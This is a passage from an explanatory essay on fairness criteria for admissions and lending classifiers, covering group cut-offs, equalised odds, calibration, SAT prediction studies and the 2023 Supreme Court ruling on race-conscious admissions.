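5. It finds a rule that puts each group at the chosen point. A group whose curve runs through the point needs a single cut-off. A group whose curve runs above it needs two. The college admits everyone above the higher cut-off, rejects everyone below the lower one and draws lots for those in between.

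The lottery is necessary because a cut-off gives the college one number to adjust per group, while equalised odds requires two rates to match. Two curves may never cross between their endpoints, or may cross only at a point that suits nobody. Equal opportunity requires only one rate to match. The college can slide each group's cut-off until the true positive rates agree, wherever the false positive rates end up, so two fixed cut-offs are enough. (In the running example even these involve drawing lots, but only because hundreds of applicants share each score.)

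Sometimes the institution has only a yes/no recommendation for each applicant, perhaps from a tool whose scores it can't see. It can still choose to admit some share of the recommended applicants and some share of the others in each group. With two groups, that makes four shares to choose. The error rates and the expected loss from mistakes are linear in these shares, so finding the best ones is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

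For example, suppose the college knew only which applicants had passed the common cut-off. To fill 800 places under equalised odds, it would admit 82% of the applicants in A who passed and 4% of those who didn't, and all of the applicants in B who passed and 10% of those who didn't. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 59.2% and a false positive rate of 20.8%, and 592 of the entrants would be qualified. With the full scores, the college can admit 624 qualified applicants, 32 more.

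Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting a classifier after training works as well as training a fair one, if the score is the true chance of being qualified given everything in the file. Their proof converts any fair rule that reads whole files into one that uses only score and group. The new rule replaces each applicant's file with one drawn at random from people in the same group with the same score, then applies the original rule to that file. It has exactly the same error rates and expected loss as the original. When the score is only close to the true chance, the adjusted rule is close to the best possible fair rule, and they give a bound on the difference.

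### The 800 places under each criterion

To satisfy equal opportunity, the college admits everyone in A's top band and picks about 134 more by lot from A's 70% band. In B, it admits everyone in the top two bands and picks about 66 more by lot from the 50% band. The table compares the average results with those of the earlier rules.

| Rule | Places, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Precision, A / B | Qualified entrants |
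|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off | 500 / 300 | 70.7% / 54.8% | 21.4% / 12.1% | 82% / 76.7% | 640 |
| Equal opportunity | 434 / 366 | 62.7% / 62.7% | 16.7% / 17.8% | 83.8% / 71.8% | 627 |
| Equalised odds | 436 / 364 | 62.4% / 62.4% | 17.6% / 17.6% | 83.0% / 72.0% | 624 |
| Demographic parity | 400 / 400 | 58.6% / 66.7% | 14.3% / 20.7% | 85% / 70% | 620 |

Equal opportunity reduces the number of qualified entrants by 13, equalised odds by 16 and parity by 20. Equal opportunity and equalised odds would each also bring the ratio of admission rates above four fifths. But they would widen the gap in precision from about 5 percentage points to 11 or 12, an example of a wider conflict between equal error rates and scores that mean the same in every group.

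Equalised odds is the only rule in the table that makes the college sort one group worse than it could. The chosen point is on B's curve, which is the lower one here, and the college reaches it by admitting B's top two bands and about 64 people from the 50% band. A's curve passes above the point, so with a false positive rate of 17.6%, the college could admit 64.2% of A's qualified applicants instead of 62.4%. To bring A down to B's level, it has to reject some A applicants with higher scores and admit others with lower ones. One way is to admit all 300 people in A's top band, 120 of the 200 in the 70% band and about 16 of the 200 in the 50% band, which leaves out 80 people with higher scores than those 16.

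With the same 436 places, the college could have admitted 365 qualified applicants from A, but under equalised odds it admits 362. Three qualified applicants lose their places to three unqualified ones, and nobody in B benefits.

The size of this waste depends on where the curves lie. With 1,000 places, the college could use the point where they cross, which has a false positive rate of 26% and a true positive rate of 74%. It would then give 538 places to A and 462 to B, without admitting anyone ahead of a higher-scoring applicant from the same group. It would admit 740 qualified applicants, as many as under a common cut-off, because the two rules differ only in how they divide places within the 50% band.

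### Later work on group cut-offs

The 2016 method prompted hundreds of papers that proposed more sophisticated ones. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether the newer methods were better. (Hardt co-invented the 2016 method.) They trained about 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, for tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. They trained some models in the ordinary way and others with methods that alter the data or the training process to improve fairness.

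Earlier comparisons often favored the newer methods, which started from better models or had to meet a looser standard. Cruz and Hardt removed the first advantage by "unprocessing" every model. They chose new cut-offs for each group to maximize accuracy alone, which showed how good the model's underlying scores were. They then took the most accurate model and set its group cut-offs to meet each permitted gap in error rates. On every dataset, this matched or beat all the other models. Because the datasets were all tables of facts about people, the finding is better evidence about scores based on grades and family income than about scores based on essays.

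Cruz and Hardt also avoid most of the waste in equalised odds by letting the groups' rates differ slightly. A linear program again finds the best rule for a given tolerance. In one of their examples, a tolerance of five percentage points removed the need for a lottery. In the running example, little more than one point would be enough, because the cut-offs for equal opportunity already give false positive rates of 16.7% and 17.8%.

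Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive a formula for the best cut-offs. They assume that the number of places is not fixed and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let *q* be the share of all applicants who belong to a given group and are qualified, which is 0.29 for A and 0.21 for B. When A has the higher true positive rate, the most accurate rule that keeps the gap within a given limit uses these cut-offs:

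A: *q*_A / (2*q*_A − *t*)  B: *q*_B / (2*q*_B + *t*)

The cut-offs follow from the effects of admitting an applicant whose chance of being qualified is *s*. Admitting her is right with probability *s* and wrong with probability 1 − *s*, so the expected net gain is 2*s* − 1. It also raises her group's true positive rate by an amount proportional to *s*/*q*. For each unit of that increase, the best rule subtracts *t* from the net gain for A's applicants and adds *t* for B's. It admits someone from A if 2*s* − 1 is greater than *ts*/*q*_A, which rearranges to the first cut-off. Both cut-offs are one half at *t* = 0, and they are about 0.55 and 0.45 at *t* = 0.05. The college uses the smallest *t* that brings the gap within its limit.

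Zeng and colleagues also prove that the loss from closing the gap by one more point is never smaller than the loss from the point before, and it is usually larger. A college that finds the loss from full equality too large may therefore be able to remove much of the gap with a small loss. In the running example, though, the loss per point is constant, because every place that moves goes from someone with a 70% chance to someone with a 50% chance.

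Newer methods use the same geometry. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) first choose the best target rates from the groups' regions, then look for the mixture of cut-offs that reaches them while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes the original method as a standard tool. Medical researchers also use it, under the name Threshold Optimizer, for instance in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of patients taking medication for opioid addiction.

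### Credit scores in 2003

To see what their criteria would cost a lender, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The study compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people. It assumed that a lender made money on borrowers with a more than 82% chance of not defaulting. This corresponded to a score of about 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates at the time.

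With complete freedom, the lender would set each group's cut-off at the score where exactly 82% did not default. The study measured other rules against the profit from that one:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Common cut-off for all groups | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify for a loan under the common cut-off. Equal opportunity closed that gap at a cost of 7.2% of the profit, less than a quarter of what parity cost. Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the lender had to sort every group as inaccurately as the one it could predict least well. This also made the lender more cautious, so good borrowers in every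 group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

These percentages are a historical illustration, not an estimate of a real lender's costs. The study counted a default on any account because this made the differences between the criteria easier to see; the chance of default on a particular new loan was far lower, about 2% at the cut-off. The comparison with the college is still useful. The college loses only three more qualified entrants under equalised odds than under equal opportunity, because the curves of A and B are close together at the relevant points, whereas the lender's curves were further apart. An institution can't know how much it will lose under equalised odds until it has plotted its own curves.

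### Worse sorting and unequal chances

One objection to equalised odds is that it can make decisions worse for one group without making them better for another. This happens to the three qualified people in A who lose their places to unqualified ones, and on a larger scale in the credit study. Defenders reply that these worse decisions give the institution a reason to improve its predictions for the worst-predicted group. The incentive is strong even when that group is small, because its poor curve limits the decisions the institution can make about every group. But the reply assumes that better data are available. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend adjusting the decisions only when an institution can no longer invest in better data. If prediction can't improve, there is little reason to sort A badly on purpose, and equal opportunity or a small tolerance for unequal error rates achieves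 nearly the same equality without doing so.

The lottery also creates sudden jumps in the probability of acceptance. Small, Sokol and colleagues point out in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that such jumps conflict with treating similar individuals alike.

Equal opportunity avoids the waste, but the "same chance" it provides is an average over each group's qualified applicants. Under the 434/366 split, a qualified applicant in the 70% band is certain of a place if she is from B and has a 67% chance if she is from A. A qualified applicant in the 30% band has no chance in either group. Cole specified that potentially successful people should have the same probability of selection "as a group". The criterion gives a college good reason to worry when its test keeps missing the qualified people in one group, but it is less help to an individual in A who asks why someone with the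 same score got in.

Both criteria also depend on knowing who is qualified. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) shows that if prejudice has affected the records, cut-offs that appear to equalize error rates can still disadvantage the worse-off group.

### Using group membership to decide

Separate cut-offs require the college to know each applicant's group when it decides, and the law may forbid it to use that information. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, found the best rule for this case. It starts from the most accurate decision for each applicant and calculates a "bias score", which is an estimate of how much reversing the decision would narrow the gap between groups, divided by the college's confidence in the decision. The rule then reverses decisions whose bias scores pass a threshold.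 A reversal is most likely for a borderline applicant whose file strongly suggests membership of one group. The rule uses one threshold for equal opportunity but must combine two bias scores for equalised odds. On three standard datasets, the method did about as well as methods that use group membership directly.

This meets the objection only in part. The college still needs group data on past applicants to build the rule, and, as Google notes, it can't check whether equal opportunity holds without group data. More importantly, the bias score depends on the probability that the applicant belongs to each group, which the program infers from the rest of the file, so the college still acts on a guess about group membership even though it no longer asks. This may satisfy someone who objects to using race because it is inaccurate or intrusive to record, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks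 race should make no difference to the decision.

### Two causes behind the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues also proved that their own criteria cannot distinguish between two situations that most people would judge differently. The same limit applies to every "oblivious" test, their term for one that uses only the label, the group and the score or decision, and ignores what the attributes in the file mean. Equalised odds, demographic parity and calibration within groups are all oblivious.

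The variable *G* is 1 for applicants in group A and −1 for those in group B, and the two groups are the same size. *Y* is 1 for qualified applicants and −1 for unqualified ones. In both situations, 88% of group A and 12% of group B are qualified.

In the first situation, each applicant's record depends only on whether they are qualified. It equals *Y* plus random noise. The file also contains something that reveals the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home, but is otherwise unrelated to being qualified. The most accurate score is the record plus *G*. Two applicants with records of 0 then get scores of 1 and −1, which correspond to 88% and 12% chances of being qualified, only because they belong to different groups, and this looks like profiling. A score that uses only the record satisfies equalised odds.

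In the second situation, a single attribute such as family wealth, *W*, determines the chance of being qualified, which is 1/(1 + e^(−2*W*)) in both groups. Group A is richer on average. The most accurate score is *W*, and it gives equally wealthy applicants the same score. To satisfy equalised odds, the college would have to use *W* − *G*, which lowers the scores of A's applicants and raises those of B's. An applicant from B with a wealth of −1 would then get the same score as an applicant from A with a wealth of 1.

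The proof uses a distribution of wealth for which the most accurate score has the same distribution within each group in both situations. A given score also means the same chance of being qualified in both. Every statistic that an oblivious test could use is therefore the same in both situations. The score fails equalised odds by the same amount, and subtracting *G* corrects it in both. The correction removes a penalty for belonging to B in the first situation, while in the second it compensates B's applicants for being poorer. Even with all the attributes in the file, the college can't tell which situation it is in unless it knows what they mean, because a file in which *W* happens to equal the record plus *G* is consistent with both.

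Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither passing nor failing their criteria proves whether a classifier is fair, but that a gap in error rates is a reason to investigate. In the running example, an investigator would start with B's qualified applicants in the middle bands and ask whether their test scores understate their ability, or whether their schools left them less prepared than their counterparts in A.

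## The case for one cut-off on a score that means the same for everyone

Under equal opportunity, the college admits every applicant from B who has a 70% chance of being qualified, but turns away a third of the applicants from A who have the same chance. On another view of fairness, the college wrongs the applicants from A whom it turns away. It has only an estimate, based on each file, of whether an applicant is qualified, so it owes applicants the most accurate estimate it can make and should require the same chance of being qualified from all of them. People who hold this view prefer the common cut-off and don't regard the unequal rates it produces as a fault.

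### Cleary's rule

Psychologists worked out what an accurate estimate requires before anyone proposed equal error rates. Cleary (1968), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for members of a group if predictions based on it are consistently wrong for them. To check this, a researcher fits one equation to all of a college's students:

Ŷ = *a* + *bX*

Here *X* is a student's test score, Ŷ is the predicted first-year grade average, and *a* and *b* are the numbers that fit the data best. The researcher compares Ŷ with the actual grade average, *Y*, and counts the equation as unbiased if the average of *Y* − Ŷ is zero in every group. If the equation under-predicts the grades of B's students, a college that relies on it will reject applicants from B in favour of weaker ones from A. If it over-predicts their grades, the college will admit weaker applicants from B over stronger ones from A.

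An average of zero can hide errors that cancel out, for example if the equation under-predicts the grades of B's strongest students and over-predicts those of its weakest. A stricter version of the rule therefore compares the groups at every score *x*:

E(*Y* | *X* = *x*, group = A) = E(*Y* | *X* = *x*, group = B)

E stands for the average. If *Y* is coded as 1 for qualified and 0 for unqualified, its average among people with the same score is the share who are qualified. The equation then requires people with the same score to have the same chance of being qualified in both groups, which is the main part of calibration within groups. The five score bands in the running example satisfy the equation exactly.

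Cleary studied Black and white students at three racially integrated colleges and first published the results in a 1966 report, also called *Test Bias*. At the two eastern colleges, she found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines. At the third, the regression line common to both groups over-predicted Black students' grades.

### Using group membership to improve the estimate

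If a common equation fails Cleary's test, a college can fit a separate equation for each group. It then uses group membership to estimate an applicant's chance of success, but requires the same minimum chance for everyone. The view therefore differs from group-blindness and sometimes conflicts with it.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to illustrate the conflict. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who applied one cut-off to these scores would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and in 2016 its Supreme Court accepted the practice because it made the estimates more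 accurate.

### Why a common cut-off admits the most qualified applicants

With 800 places, no rule that relies on the same scores can be expected to admit more qualified applicants than the common cut-off. To prove this, let *s*ᵢ be applicant *i*'s chance of being qualified. Let *d*ᵢ be 1 if some rival rule admits the applicant, 0 if it rejects them, and a number in between if it draws lots. The expected number of qualified entrants is then the sum of *s*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all applicants. Let *d*\*ᵢ be the decision under the common cut-off, and let *t* be 0.6, which lies between the last band admitted and the first band rejected. For every applicant,

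(*s*ᵢ − *t*)(*d*\*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) ≥ 0

In the top two bands, the first bracket is positive, and the second can't be negative because the common cut-off admits everyone there. In the lower bands, the first bracket is negative, and the second can't be positive because the common cut-off admits nobody. Adding up over all applicants gives

Σ*s*ᵢ*d*\*ᵢ − Σ*s*ᵢ*d*ᵢ ≥ *t*(Σ*d*\*ᵢ − Σ*d*ᵢ) = 0

The right-hand side is zero because both rules fill 800 places. No rival can therefore be expected to admit more qualified applicants than the common cut-off, which is expected to admit 640.

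The proof also shows why the other criteria admit fewer qualified entrants. Each place moved from the 70% band to the 50% band means 0.2 fewer qualified entrants on average. Demographic parity requires moving 100 places, equalised odds 80 and equal opportunity about 66.

A similar argument applies when places are not limited. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* assigns a value to each of the four possible results. In admissions, let *b*₁ be the benefit of admitting a qualified applicant and *b*₀ the benefit of rejecting an unqualified one. Let *c*₁ be the cost of rejecting a qualified applicant and *c*₀ the cost of admitting an unqualified one. Admitting someone with chance *s* is worth *sb*₁ − (1 − *s*)*c*₀ on average, and rejecting them is worth (1 − *s*)*b*₀ − *sc*₁. Admission is at least as good when

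*s* ≥ (*b*₀ + *c*₀) / (*b*₀ + *b*₁ + *c*₀ + *c*₁)

Suppose the college considers only the harm of wrong decisions, and judges admitting an unqualified applicant to be twice as bad as rejecting a qualified one. The cut-off is then two thirds, and the college admits the same 800 people as before.

The formula has no term for group, so separate cut-offs make sense only if benefits or costs differ between groups. A college that gives each group 400 places admits some applicants from B with a 50% chance of being qualified ahead of applicants from A with a 70% chance. To justify this by results, it would have to value a qualified entrant from B at least 1.4 times as much as one from A.

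*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* accepts that a diverse student body may benefit everyone, and that an institution with limited places might give priority to one group. It recommends stating the benefits and drawbacks openly and deriving the cut-offs from them. The 2023 version of the paper finds that policies based on the usual fairness criteria are typically Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal the institution cares about. Equalised odds comes close to being Pareto-dominated in the running example, where three qualified applicants from A lose their places and no one in B benefits.

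The proof doesn't show that the number of qualified entrants is the right thing to maximise. In lending, a common cut-off can be best for each group separately, because much of the harm from a default falls on the borrower. A college with 800 places can't make that argument to group B, which would have more qualified entrants if it were given more of them.

### Infra-marginality

Critics of a common cut-off object that it produces different true positive rates in different groups. Defenders reply that, because of infra-marginality, this gap is the wrong measure of unequal treatment. Requiring a higher chance of success from group B than from group A would change decisions only for applicants near the cut-off, but error rates also count applicants far from it.

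The formula for the true positive rate makes the problem easier to see. If *n*(*s*) is the number of a group's applicants with score *s*, and the cut-off is *t*, the rate is

Σ *s* · *n*(*s*), over scores of *t* and above / Σ *s* · *n*(*s*), over all scores

With calibrated scores and a common cut-off, *s* and *t* mean the same in both groups, and only *n*(*s*) differs. The false positive rate has the same form, with 1 − *s* in place of *s*, and precision also depends on *n*(*s*). So if the groups' scores are spread differently, these rates will differ except by coincidence, even if the college treats applicants at the margin equally.

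Infra-marginality can also hide discrimination. Suppose the college had only 700 places and gave them to everyone in A's top two bands, everyone in B's top band and half of B's 70% band. An applicant in the 70% band would be certain of a place if she came from A but have only an even chance if she came from B. Yet precision would be 82% in A and 80% in B, so an observer who compared only how well the entrants did might conclude that the college had been slightly lenient towards B.

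*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) therefore measures how far a classifier's decisions differ from those of a single cut-off on the true chances. In the example, demographic parity changes the decisions for 200 of the 2,000 applicants, equalised odds for 160 and equal opportunity for about 133.

The gap in error rates can sometimes be avoided. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, derive the exact conditions under which a calibrated score can also give equal error rates at a common cut-off. Their algorithm searches for the most accurate calibrated score that keeps the gap as small as possible. When applied to COMPAS, it removed the gap. But the algorithm may have to reject a more accurate score, which people who want the best estimate for each applicant will object to.

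Anyone who explains a gap by infra-marginality also has to show that the scores are right for both groups. In the earlier case where biased measurement had lowered B's scores, the lowest-scoring people admitted from B actually have a 90% chance of being qualified, and the highest-scoring people rejected from B have a 70% chance. The college therefore requires more from B than from A while appearing to apply one standard.

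### Whether admission tests predict equally well

Researchers have compared predicted and actual grades by group for more than half a century. Temp (1971), in a study also called *Test Bias*, looked at 13 integrated institutions, focusing on whether equations suited to white students would under-predict Black students' grades. Black students as a group did about as well as predicted, or worse. Later studies found the same pattern. Zwick's *Eliminating standardized tests in college admissions* quotes the educational researcher Robert Linn, who observed in 1983 that this pattern contradicted the common belief that tests underestimate how well minority students will perform.

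The College Board, which owns the SAT, has published some of the largest studies. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 223,858 students who entered 171 colleges in 2017. At each college, the study fitted one equation for all groups to predict first-year grades, then averaged the difference between actual and predicted grades for each group. A minus sign in the table means that a group did worse than predicted, on average. For comparison, the average grade was 3.03.

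| Group | Predicted from school grades | Predicted from SAT | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Men | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Asian | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Black | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| White | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Parents without a high school diploma | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| A parent with a graduate degree | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

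By Cleary's rule, the equations are biased against women and in favour of Black students. School grades produce larger average errors than the SAT for every racial group in the table, so a college that dropped the test and relied on grades would over-predict Black and Hispanic students' results by more. Most of the errors are small. When grades and SAT scores were used together, only one group, 319 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, had an average error of at least 0.2 standard deviations, the usual minimum for a small effect.

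The errors for men and women still matter near a cut-off. Women earned about 0.2 grade points more than men with the same predicted average, so a college that wanted a score to mean the same for everyone would adjust its estimates for sex. However, some of that difference may come from the courses students choose, because departments grade differently. *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity of the SAT*, a study of 363,004 students at 107 institutions, found that SAT scores predicted performance more closely when it accounted for course choice.

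National averages can also hide errors at individual colleges. *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2016) compared predictions by sex and by race at 176 colleges, with about 478,000 students in the comparison by sex and smaller samples for race. The size of the errors varied between colleges by more than sampling and other statistical causes could explain. A college therefore has to test its own equation rather than rely on the national result.

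A University of California Academic Senate task force (2020) studied how closely tests predicted grades within each group, using data on 90,504 students who entered between 2010 and 2012. High school grades explained 16% of the variation in first-year college grades, SAT scores explained 21%, and the two together explained 26%. Adding the SAT to high school grades raised the share explained from 12% to 22% among students from families earning less than $30,000, but only from 17% to 20% among those from families earning more than $120,000. It also raised the share more for Black students (from 9% to 17%) than for white students (from 14% to 18%).

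These figures are evidence that the test helps to sort applicants within disadvantaged groups, but they can't establish whether Cleary's rule is met, because an equation can rank a group's members well and still give all of them predictions that are too low. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. In the College Board's national data, the SAT's correlation with first-year grades was 0.44 for Black students and 0.50 for white students, after a correction for the narrow range of scores at each college.

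The task force recommended keeping the tests while the university developed a replacement, and the Senate's assembly endorsed its report in April 2020. PACE (2020), a research centre on Californian education policy, objected that the evidence did not support the recommendations and that they were unlikely to make admissions fairer. The university later stopped considering test scores.

### Evidence from highly selective colleges

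In a more recent study, *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) examined 14,620 students who entered several Ivy-Plus colleges (the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) between 2017 and 2023. They let the line relating test scores to first-year grades differ in height and slope for each group, while holding constant school grades, family income and other facts in the file.

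An extra 100 SAT points was associated with a college GPA about 0.1 higher, and this slope was similar across groups. The groups differed more in their grades at a given score. At an SAT score of 1400, students from under-represented racial and ethnic groups had GPAs 0.11 lower than other students. The gap was 0.07 for students whose parents had not been to college and 0.04 for those from low-income families. For students from less advantaged high schools it was 0.03, which could be due to chance.

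Friedman and colleagues conclude that the tests show no calibration bias, by which they mean that the tests don't under-predict the grades of disadvantaged students. This is good evidence against the claim that these students will earn higher first-year grades than their scores predict. But it doesn't show that a score means the same for everyone. A gap of 0.11 is equivalent to about 100 SAT points, and by Cleary's definition it is an error in favour of the under-represented groups.

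The studies include only people who enrolled, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to all applicants. A selective college admits someone with a low score only if something else in the file is impressive. Friedman and colleagues note that this doesn't affect their comparison if those other strengths are related to test scores in the same way in every group. That may not be true, because selective colleges could take race into account until the Supreme Court's decision in 2023, and some may have admitted minority applicants whose files were weaker in other respects than those of white applicants with the same score. If so, the over-prediction would be larger among enrolled students than among all applicants.

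Selective colleges don't apply a common cut-off to test scores. Dartmouth researchers Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) found in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants from Disadvantaged Backgrounds* that reporting test scores multiplied the chance of admission by 2.4 for high-achieving applicants whose parents had not been to college. They explain that elite colleges judge a score against the applicant's background, so the same score can be ordinary for one applicant and impressive for another. On the view that everyone should need the same chance of success, colleges may do this only if background improves the prediction. In the Ivy-Plus results, disadvantaged students earned slightly lower first-year grades than others with the same score, so a college that gives them extra credit must be aiming at something other than first-year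 grades, such as what they will achieve later or how much they will gain from the place.

### Calibrated scores from coarse information

A score can be calibrated within groups and still be very unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* compares this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A bank could estimate risk from neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants default at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank turns away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

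The college could similarly ignore everything in the files of B's applicants and give each of them the group's average chance of being qualified, 42%. The score would still be calibrated, because 42% of the applicants given that score would be qualified. With a common cut-off, the college would admit everyone in A's top three bands, 700 people, and draw lots for 100 places among B's applicants. Only 10% of B's qualified applicants would get in, compared with 88% of A's.

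Defenders of the common cut-off can condemn this policy because they require the best available estimate, and calibration is only a by-product of that estimate. The policy also harms the college, which admits 552 qualified applicants when it could have admitted 640. An outsider with access to the files could expose the problem by showing that the ignored information predicts who in group B is qualified.

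The reply works less well when the missing information was never in the files. A college may have used everything it has and still know little about B's applicants, perhaps because it has seldom admitted anyone from their schools. In Cole's made-up case, this lack of information meant that choosing the applicants with the best predicted results shut out the whole minority group. By the common cut-off standard, the college has treated those applicants fairly, unless it also had a duty to find out more about them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* partly supports such a duty, since it warns that designers can produce the effects of redlining by inadvertently leaving out important predictors. But a common cut-off puts less pressure on a college to look for better information than equal opportunity does.

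### Over-prediction and conditions at college

Over-prediction seems to favour the groups it affects, so correcting it would count against them. If students from B earn lower grades than others with the same score, a college that wants accurate estimates should lower its predictions for B's applicants. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, that would mean treating an applicant from an under-represented group as if she had scored about 100 points lower. Yet the college may be responsible for the lower grades. Marini and colleagues list several possible causes, including earlier schooling, how well students adjust to college and how strictly their courses are graded. If students from B do worse because the college gives them too little support, the lower prediction is accurate, but it puts applicants at a disadvantage because of a problem the college could fix.

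Some evidence suggests that earlier schooling matters more than race itself. Among students who left New York City's public high schools in 2011 and entered the City University of New York, the racial differences in prediction disappeared when students were compared with others from the same high school. If the university had treated Black and Hispanic students worse, we would expect a gap even between students from the same school. But these students attended a single, largely commuter university, and the result may not hold at a residential college, where students depend more on campus life.

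A defender of the common cut-off can also argue that a college can use over-prediction to identify where students need more support. The University of California's task force recommended that the university study and expand its academic support, partly because students admitted with low scores were more likely to leave. Until that support improves, the college still has to decide whether to lower its estimates for the students who lack it.

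Whether a score means the same for every group depends partly on the outcome used as the label. In the College Board's data, the SAT over-predicted Black students' grades, but Black students were about as likely to return for a second year as all students with similar scores. Among students who scored between 1000 and 1190, 81% of Black students returned, compared with 80% of all students, and the two rates were within two percentage points in every other score band. Some other groups differed more, with 82% of women and 77% of men returning in the 1000 to 1190 band. A college that defined "qualified" by first-year grades would therefore have a statistical reason to lower its estimates for Black applicants, but it would have almost no such reason if it defined "qualified" as returning for a second year.

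## The case for leaving group membership out of the decision

A college that lowered its estimates for Black applicants might predict first-year grades more accurately, but it would treat two people with identical files differently because of their race. Many people think this is wrong whichever group gains. They think a fair college makes group-blind decisions, which don't use race or sex as inputs. Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity and calibration within groups, which all concern a classifier's results, group-blindness concerns its inputs.

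### The 2023 ruling and the dissent

The US Supreme Court adopted a version of this principle for race in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). Harvard's readers could consider race in an applicant's overall rating, and its committees could consider it in later decisions. Readers at the University of North Carolina could give an applicant a "plus" for race. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that both programmes violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Harvard is private, but Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by recipients of federal funds, and the Court applies the same standard under both laws.

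That standard, strict scrutiny, allows a racial classification only if it is necessary to achieve a compelling interest. Outside admissions, the Court had recognised only two such interests: remedying specific, identified cases of unlawful discrimination, and preventing serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The universities relied on the educational benefits of diversity, such as training leaders and encouraging the exchange of ideas. Roberts considered these goals worthy but too vague for a court to measure. He also thought the racial categories were too crude to serve them, since a college that counts all Asian students together can't tell whether it has enough South Asian students.

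The majority's other objections come closer to a principle about individuals. Harvard had argued that its use of race, like a preference for good musicians, did not penalise everyone else. Roberts answered that admissions are "zero-sum", and cited a finding that Harvard's use of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. He added that preferring applicants for their race as such assumes that people of one race think alike, and that judging people by ancestry demeans them. The majority also objected that neither university could say when its programme would end.

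Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2023) dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and, in the North Carolina case, by Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that Congress had rejected wording to make the Fourteenth Amendment explicitly colour-blind. In the same years, Congress funded schools and colleges for Black people and passed a civil rights law guaranteeing people of every race the rights "enjoyed by white citizens". Sotomayor concluded that the amendment permits race-conscious measures that promote equality, and that ignoring race in a segregated society entrenches inequality. She disagreed with the majority's view that classifying people by race is itself the wrong. In her view, the wrong is the subordination of one race by another, which a classification can help to end.

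### Which admission rules the ruling excludes

The ruling concerned human readers, but most of its consequences for classifiers are clear. If A and B are racial groups, a college that requires a score of 0.7 from A and 0.5 from B gives people with the same score different results because of race. The ruling therefore prohibits the scheme with 400 places for each group and the group cut-offs that produce equal opportunity and equalised odds. It also prohibits adjusting each group's scores towards a common distribution, because the size of the adjustment depends on the applicant's group. A separate prediction equation for each racial group has the same problem, even if the college's only aim is accuracy.

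The ruling does not settle when colleges may classify applicants by sex, which other laws govern because Title VI covers only race, colour and national origin. Under the ruling, an applicant may still write about how race has affected her life, but the college may give credit only for something individual, such as the courage she showed. A human reader can at least try to distinguish signs of courage from mentions of race. If a college trains a program to score essays, it may be hard to establish which of the two raises the score.

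A college can measure results by group without changing any applicant's result if it calculates each group's true positive rate after sending its offers. The majority objected to Harvard's practice of comparing the racial make-up of the emerging class with the previous year's and giving extra attention to applicants from groups whose numbers had dropped. A harder case is a college that uses racial data to train its classifier but withholds the data when scoring new applicants. The ruling didn't address such models, though Roberts warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

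### Neutral rules and racial aims

Colleges and schools that want a more mixed intake can use criteria that don't include race. A percentage plan, such as the one Texas adopted in 1997, guarantees places at public universities to students near the top of their own high school's class. Such a plan can raise a group's admission rate if many of the group's members attend schools where few students have high test scores, so its effect depends on how segregated the schools are. Other institutions give preference to applicants from poor families or neighbourhoods.

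Courts disagree about when such a rule amounts to racial discrimination. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, parents challenged a new admissions policy at a selective public high school in Virginia. They lost partly because Asian American students' share of the places was still larger than their share of the applications, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The Supreme Court refused to hear their appeal.

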